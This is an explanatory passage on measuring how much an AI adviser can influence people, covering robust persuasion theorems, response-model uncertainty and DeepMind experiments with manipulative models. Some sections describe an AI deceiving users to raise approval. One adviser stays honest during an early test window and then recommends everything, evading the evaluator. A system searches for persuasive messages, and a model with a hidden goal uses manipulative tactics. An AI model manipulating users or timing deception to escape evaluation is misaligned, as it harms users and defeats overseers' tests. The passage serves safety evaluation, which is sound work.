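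Hong and colleagues, by contrast, proved that a small mistake about how much someone values the future can cause only a small divergence. The two results are compatible because Skalse and Abate require the inferred wants to imply exactly the right choices, and they expect small mistakes to give roughly the right ones. But Hong and colleagues' limit on the divergence can be very high. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.95 and 0.90, the limit is 40, which is too large to be useful.

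A wrong model can also be worse than none. In simulations in *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021), a robot watched people with systematic biases, such as caring too little about the future or overestimating their control over events. If the robot treated these biases as random noise, it sometimes ended up further from the truth than if it had ignored the people and kept its initial beliefs. For example, if there are 64 equally likely possibilities for what a person wants, a robot that learns nothing gives the true one a probability of 1/64, or about 0.016, while a robot that confidently misreads the person's behaviour may give it 0.001.

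Chan and colleagues also found that knowing the type of bias helped the robot, even when it didn't know the bias's exact strength. When the robot modelled people correctly, some biases made their preferences easier to infer than perfect rationality would have. In their driving example, a rational driver behaves the same way whether or not they care much about speed, but a short-sighted driver starts to overtake on the wrong side if they like speed and stays in lane if they don't. Noise similarly revealed the strength of the follower's preferences in Wu and colleagues' leader–follower game.

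### From inferred wants to influence

These results apply only partly to measuring influence. A wrong β doesn't change the inferred ranking of what people want, but it does change predictions of how much an AI system can influence them. For example, the careful and the careless chooser described earlier both approve 73% of the time and both prefer to approve, but making approval more attractive raises the careful one's approval rate much more.

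Hong and colleagues average the divergence over the situations that people actually get into, but an influence score may depend on how people would respond to something the AI has never done. For instance, habit and informed reasoning lead to the same choices while the adviser is honest, so the average divergence between them is zero. Yet the influence scores differ by 1 once the adviser recommends everything.

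An AI system that seeks influence can also choose which situations arise. Suppose a model of human responses is right about 999 of 1,000 messages and badly wrong about the other one. Its average error is tiny, but a system that experiments with many messages may discover the exception and then use it every time. The contrived errors in Hong and colleagues' first result are unlikely to occur by chance, but a search for persuasive messages could find similar ones.

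The largest biases in the approval case came from wrong assumptions about what people believe about the adviser. In reward inference, the nearest equivalent is a wrong assumption about how people think their actions lead to outcomes, and none of the standard models is robust to that kind of mistake. This is only an analogy, but it suggests that evaluators should measure users' beliefs about an AI system before refining their estimates of β.

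### Limits that cover all near-best responses

One remedy is for the evaluator to assume only that people never choose anything much worse than their best option, and find the range of scores consistent with that, rather than choose an exact response model. *Persuading a Behavioral Agent* (Chen and Lin, 2023) does this for a sender who commits to a policy that the receiver knows. The receiver may pick any option whose expected utility is within γ of the best.

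Their main theorem states that the sender's highest possible payoff then stays within

γ / (μ_min × Δ)

of its value for a perfectly rational receiver. Here μ_min is the probability of the least likely state, and Δ is the smallest amount the receiver can lose by choosing wrongly when they know the state. The limit holds whether the receiver's choices within that margin are the best or the worst for the sender.

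Chen and Lin illustrate their idea with the prosecutor and judge behind the approval case, where μ_min is 0.3 and Δ is 1. If people never give up more than 0.03 in expected utility, the theorem puts the best committed adviser's score between 0.50 and 0.70. The exact range, which can be calculated in this simple case, is 0.58 to 0.62.

The proof relies on giving people more than a bare minimum of reason to follow the advice. Suppose the adviser follows its original plan nine times in ten and gives honest advice the rest of the time. It then recommends 39% of bad proposals instead of 43%, and a person who hears "approve" believes that the proposal is good with probability 0.53 instead of 0.50. The adviser gets 57% approval instead of 60%, but this result no longer depends on how people break ties. Chen and Lin use the same step to prove the upper limit. If an adviser could get much more than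 60% approval from slightly careless people, a small change to its policy would make it work almost as well on perfectly rational people, which is impossible because no adviser can get more than 60% from them.

The theorem requires every option to be the single best choice in some state. Without this condition, a sender's payoff can fall to zero. In one of Chen and Lin's examples, the receiver gains only by taking the second action in the second state and is otherwise indifferent. The sender gains only if the receiver takes the first action in the first state. A receiver who breaks ties in the sender's favour gives the sender an average payoff of 1/2, while one who always takes the second action gives the sender nothing.

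For realistic amounts of noise, the limits are too wide to help. Chen and Lin show that a Boltzmann-rational person choosing between two options picks one within ln(2β)/β of the best with probability at least 1 − 1/β. In the approval case, at β = 100 this gives a score of 0.60 ± 0.19. At β = 20 the margin is 0.66, which rules out no possible score. The experimental estimates of β that Wu and colleagues cite range only from 4 to 16.

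The theorem may not apply at all to people who don't know the AI's policy. If someone wrongly believes the adviser and so approves every proposal, they give up 0.4 per proposal. With γ at 0.4, the margin is 1.33, and the theorem again excludes nothing.

Chen and Lin also considered receivers who learn from experience without knowing the sender's current policy. The sender can still do almost as well against these learners as against a rational receiver, but the upper limit no longer holds, because they found a game in which the sender does much better against a learner.

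In the approval case, a simple learning rule protects people on average. Suppose a user approves recommended proposals as long as at least half of the earlier recommendations turned out good. The adviser is honest for 400 proposals and recommends 120 of them. It then recommends all of the next 300, of which 90 are good and 210 are bad. By the end, the user has seen 210 good and 210 bad recommendations and has approved 420 of the 700 proposals, or 60%. The adviser can't push the approval rate much above 60% in the long run, however it times its lies. But it had complete control over the last 300 proposals, and an evaluator who tested it only during the first 400 would have measured a score of 0.30.

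### How hard the limits are to calculate

In *Computational Aspects of Bayesian Persuasion under Approximate Best Response*, Yang and Zhang (2024) looked for the policy that guarantees the sender the highest payoff when the receiver may choose any near-best option. In their example, a seller recommends every good apple and almost as many bad ones as a rational buyer will tolerate. This works like the approval case and is just as fragile. The buyer stops buying if they think the share of good apples is 0.32 instead of one-third, or if they value a good apple at 0.98 instead of 1.

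Yang and Zhang found efficient methods for calculating the exact answer when there are few possible states or few options. Without either restriction, no efficient method exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. An approve-or-reject decision has only two options, so it is manageable in principle, but a long conversation about someone's career has too many possible states and options for these methods to be efficient.

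They also found that two messages may not be enough, even for a choice between two actions. In one example with three states, a sender who could only recommend one action or the other could guarantee at most half of what a sender with more messages could. An evaluator who tested only plain recommendations could miss much of the influence an AI system could reliably achieve with more varied messages. Even the correct figure covers only what the sender can guarantee. A safety evaluator also needs to know the most the sender might get, and Chen and Lin's upper limit is more useful for that.

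### Planning for noise when unsure

Someone choosing a policy without knowing how others will respond could plan for some noise by default. Rahman and colleagues tested this in their decoy games by comparing a defence designed for a noisy attacker with one designed for a perfectly rational attacker who breaks ties in the defender's favour. They tried six assumed values of β against six true values in each of four games, and the noise-based defence did better in all 144 comparisons.

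The gains were mostly small. In the main game, with 16 machines, they ranged from 0.03 to 0.49 on payoffs of about −77. The average gain was 0.19, or about a quarter of one percent. The abstract reports gains of 46% to 175%, which come from a separate set of 25 games with payoffs rescaled for each, and are hard to reconcile with the margins in the main game.

The gains arise because the standard defence left five machines equally attractive to the attacker and assumed that the attacker would pick the one that suited the defender. A noisy attacker spreads its attacks evenly over all five, so the defender expected −76.9 and got about −77.4. In another game that scored the machines' weaknesses differently, the tied machines differed more in value to the defender, and the shortfall was about 17 points. The best committed adviser in the approval case has the same weakness, because it leaves the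 person indifferent and relies on them to approve.

Rahman and colleagues then tried the noise-based defence against 18 attackers, including some that followed quite different rules. It won against 12, roughly tied with 2 and lost narrowly to 4. The losses ranged from 0.12 to 0.24 and came against attackers that concentrated on a single best target. All the attackers were simulated, so the results support planning for noise but don't show how human attackers behave.

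An AI adviser could protect itself in the same way. Against people with a β of 20, the policy designed for a β of 5 scores 0.44, while the policy designed for perfectly rational people scores 0.30. Against people who really are perfectly rational, the first policy still scores 0.44, but the second scores 0.60. An evaluator should therefore not assume that a capable system will choose a policy that fails as soon as people make mistakes.

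Planning for noise protects whoever chooses the policy, but only against some kinds of error. For example, if people believe an adviser that recommends everything, an evaluator who assumes they are informed and have a β of 5 still predicts a score of 0, the same as one who assumes perfect rationality.

### Reporting a range

An evaluator can also report scores under several models. For the best committed adviser, values of β from 1 to 20 give scores from 0.009 to 0.497. If a developer has decided not to release any adviser that scores above 0.25, the scores show that the decision depends on whether β is above or below a value slightly less than 5, so the developer knows to measure β next.

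Deciding which models to include is difficult. If the range covers people who believe everything the adviser tells them, its upper end rises to 1, because the adviser could recommend every proposal. If it also covers people who reject everything, its lower end is 0. A range from 0 to 1 is correct for almost any system, so it can't help anyone choose between two systems.

Data on users' beliefs can narrow the range of possible influence scores. Suppose an evaluator asks 400 users how often they think the adviser recommends bad proposals, and 30% give answers low enough that following the advice makes sense to them. If people act on their stated beliefs, an adviser that recommends everything has a score of about 0.30, or between 0.26 and 0.34 allowing for sampling error. This is far more informative than a range from 0 to 1, but it also depends on users' beliefs staying the same.

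A range of scores would be more useful than a single average over all the models. If an evaluator thinks it equally likely that everyone believes the adviser and that nobody does, the average score is 0.5, which is wrong in both cases. The average also depends on how likely the evaluator considers each model, and there is little evidence for judging that.

### Testing the system on people

The most direct remedy is to measure how people respond to the system itself. The nine studies by Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind are among the largest attempts to do this. Some participants talked to a model that the researchers had given a hidden goal and told to use specific manipulative tactics. Others talked to a model that had the same goal but no prescribed tactics, and was told not to deceive or invent facts. The control group read cards that favoured one side.

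The results depended on the subject:

- On public policy, people in both AI groups were more likely than the control group to strengthen or reverse their views, and to agree to sign a petition. There was no significant difference in their willingness to donate part of their bonus.
- On finance, both AI groups were more likely to strengthen or reverse their views and to put bonus money into the investment plan they had chosen. Telling the model to use manipulative tactics made people more likely to strengthen their views, but had no other significant effect.
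- On health, people were more likely to reverse their views only when the model had instructions to manipulate. When it had only a goal, they were less likely to strengthen their views than people who read the cards. Neither AI group differed significantly from the control group in what people did afterwards.

In the public policy conversations, the model used at least one manipulative tactic in 30.3% of its replies when told to and in 8.8% when given only a goal. Yet people's views and actions did not differ significantly between the two conditions. Appeals to fear or guilt were correlated with less change in people's views, and attacks on other groups were correlated with more. These correlations don't show that the tactics caused the differences, since people who resisted may have prompted the model to try fear or guilt.

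Akbulut and colleagues report their effects as odds ratios, which compare the odds of an outcome in the AI group with the odds in the control group. Converting an odds ratio to an influence score requires the control group's rate. If half of the control group signs a petition, an odds ratio of 2 means 67% of the AI group signs, for a score of 0.17. If only 1% of the control group signs, the same ratio gives a score of 0.01.

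Other experiments suggest some reasons why people change their minds. Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2025 study of political persuasion by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which the amount of factual content in a model's replies mattered more than the model's size or how much it tailored its arguments to the individual. This suggests that people treat much of what an AI says as evidence, so their trust in it matters. The role of tailoring is unsettled, since Akbulut and colleagues also cite a study in which messages written for a person's psychological profile were clearly more persuasive than generic ones.

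### New policies and forewarned people

An experiment measures how participants respond to the policies they encounter, given what they know at the time. The participants in the DeepMind studies didn't know that the model had a hidden goal. If the press later reported that a product had such a goal, only some users would hear about it. To predict the product's influence after that, an evaluator would need to know how many users had heard and how they would react, which again requires a response model.

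Experimenters can reduce this problem by varying both the AI's policy and what people know about it. The table shows approval rates in the approval case under four response models.

| Adviser | Believes it is honest, no errors | Believes it is honest, β = 5 | Knows the policy, perfectly rational | Knows the policy, β = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 12% | 0% | 12% |
| Recommends no bad proposals | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
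| Recommends 3/7 of bad proposals | 60% | 60% | 60% | 30% |
| Recommends all bad proposals | 100% | 99% | 0% | 12% |

A test with an honest adviser gives 30% under every model, however many people take part. Adding a group with no adviser shows whether people make errors, and adding a group whose adviser recommends everything shows whether people believe the adviser. With about 100 people in each group, differences this large would be easy to detect. Telling half of each group the adviser's policy would also show how much a warning helps.

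No experiment can include every policy that a future system might adopt, and researchers can't test some of the most important conditions. Akbulut and colleagues point out that causing participants real harm would be unethical, so their studies put only small bonuses at stake. An evaluator who applies the results to decisions about savings or health has to assume how β and trust change with the stakes, and needs separate evidence for those assumptions.
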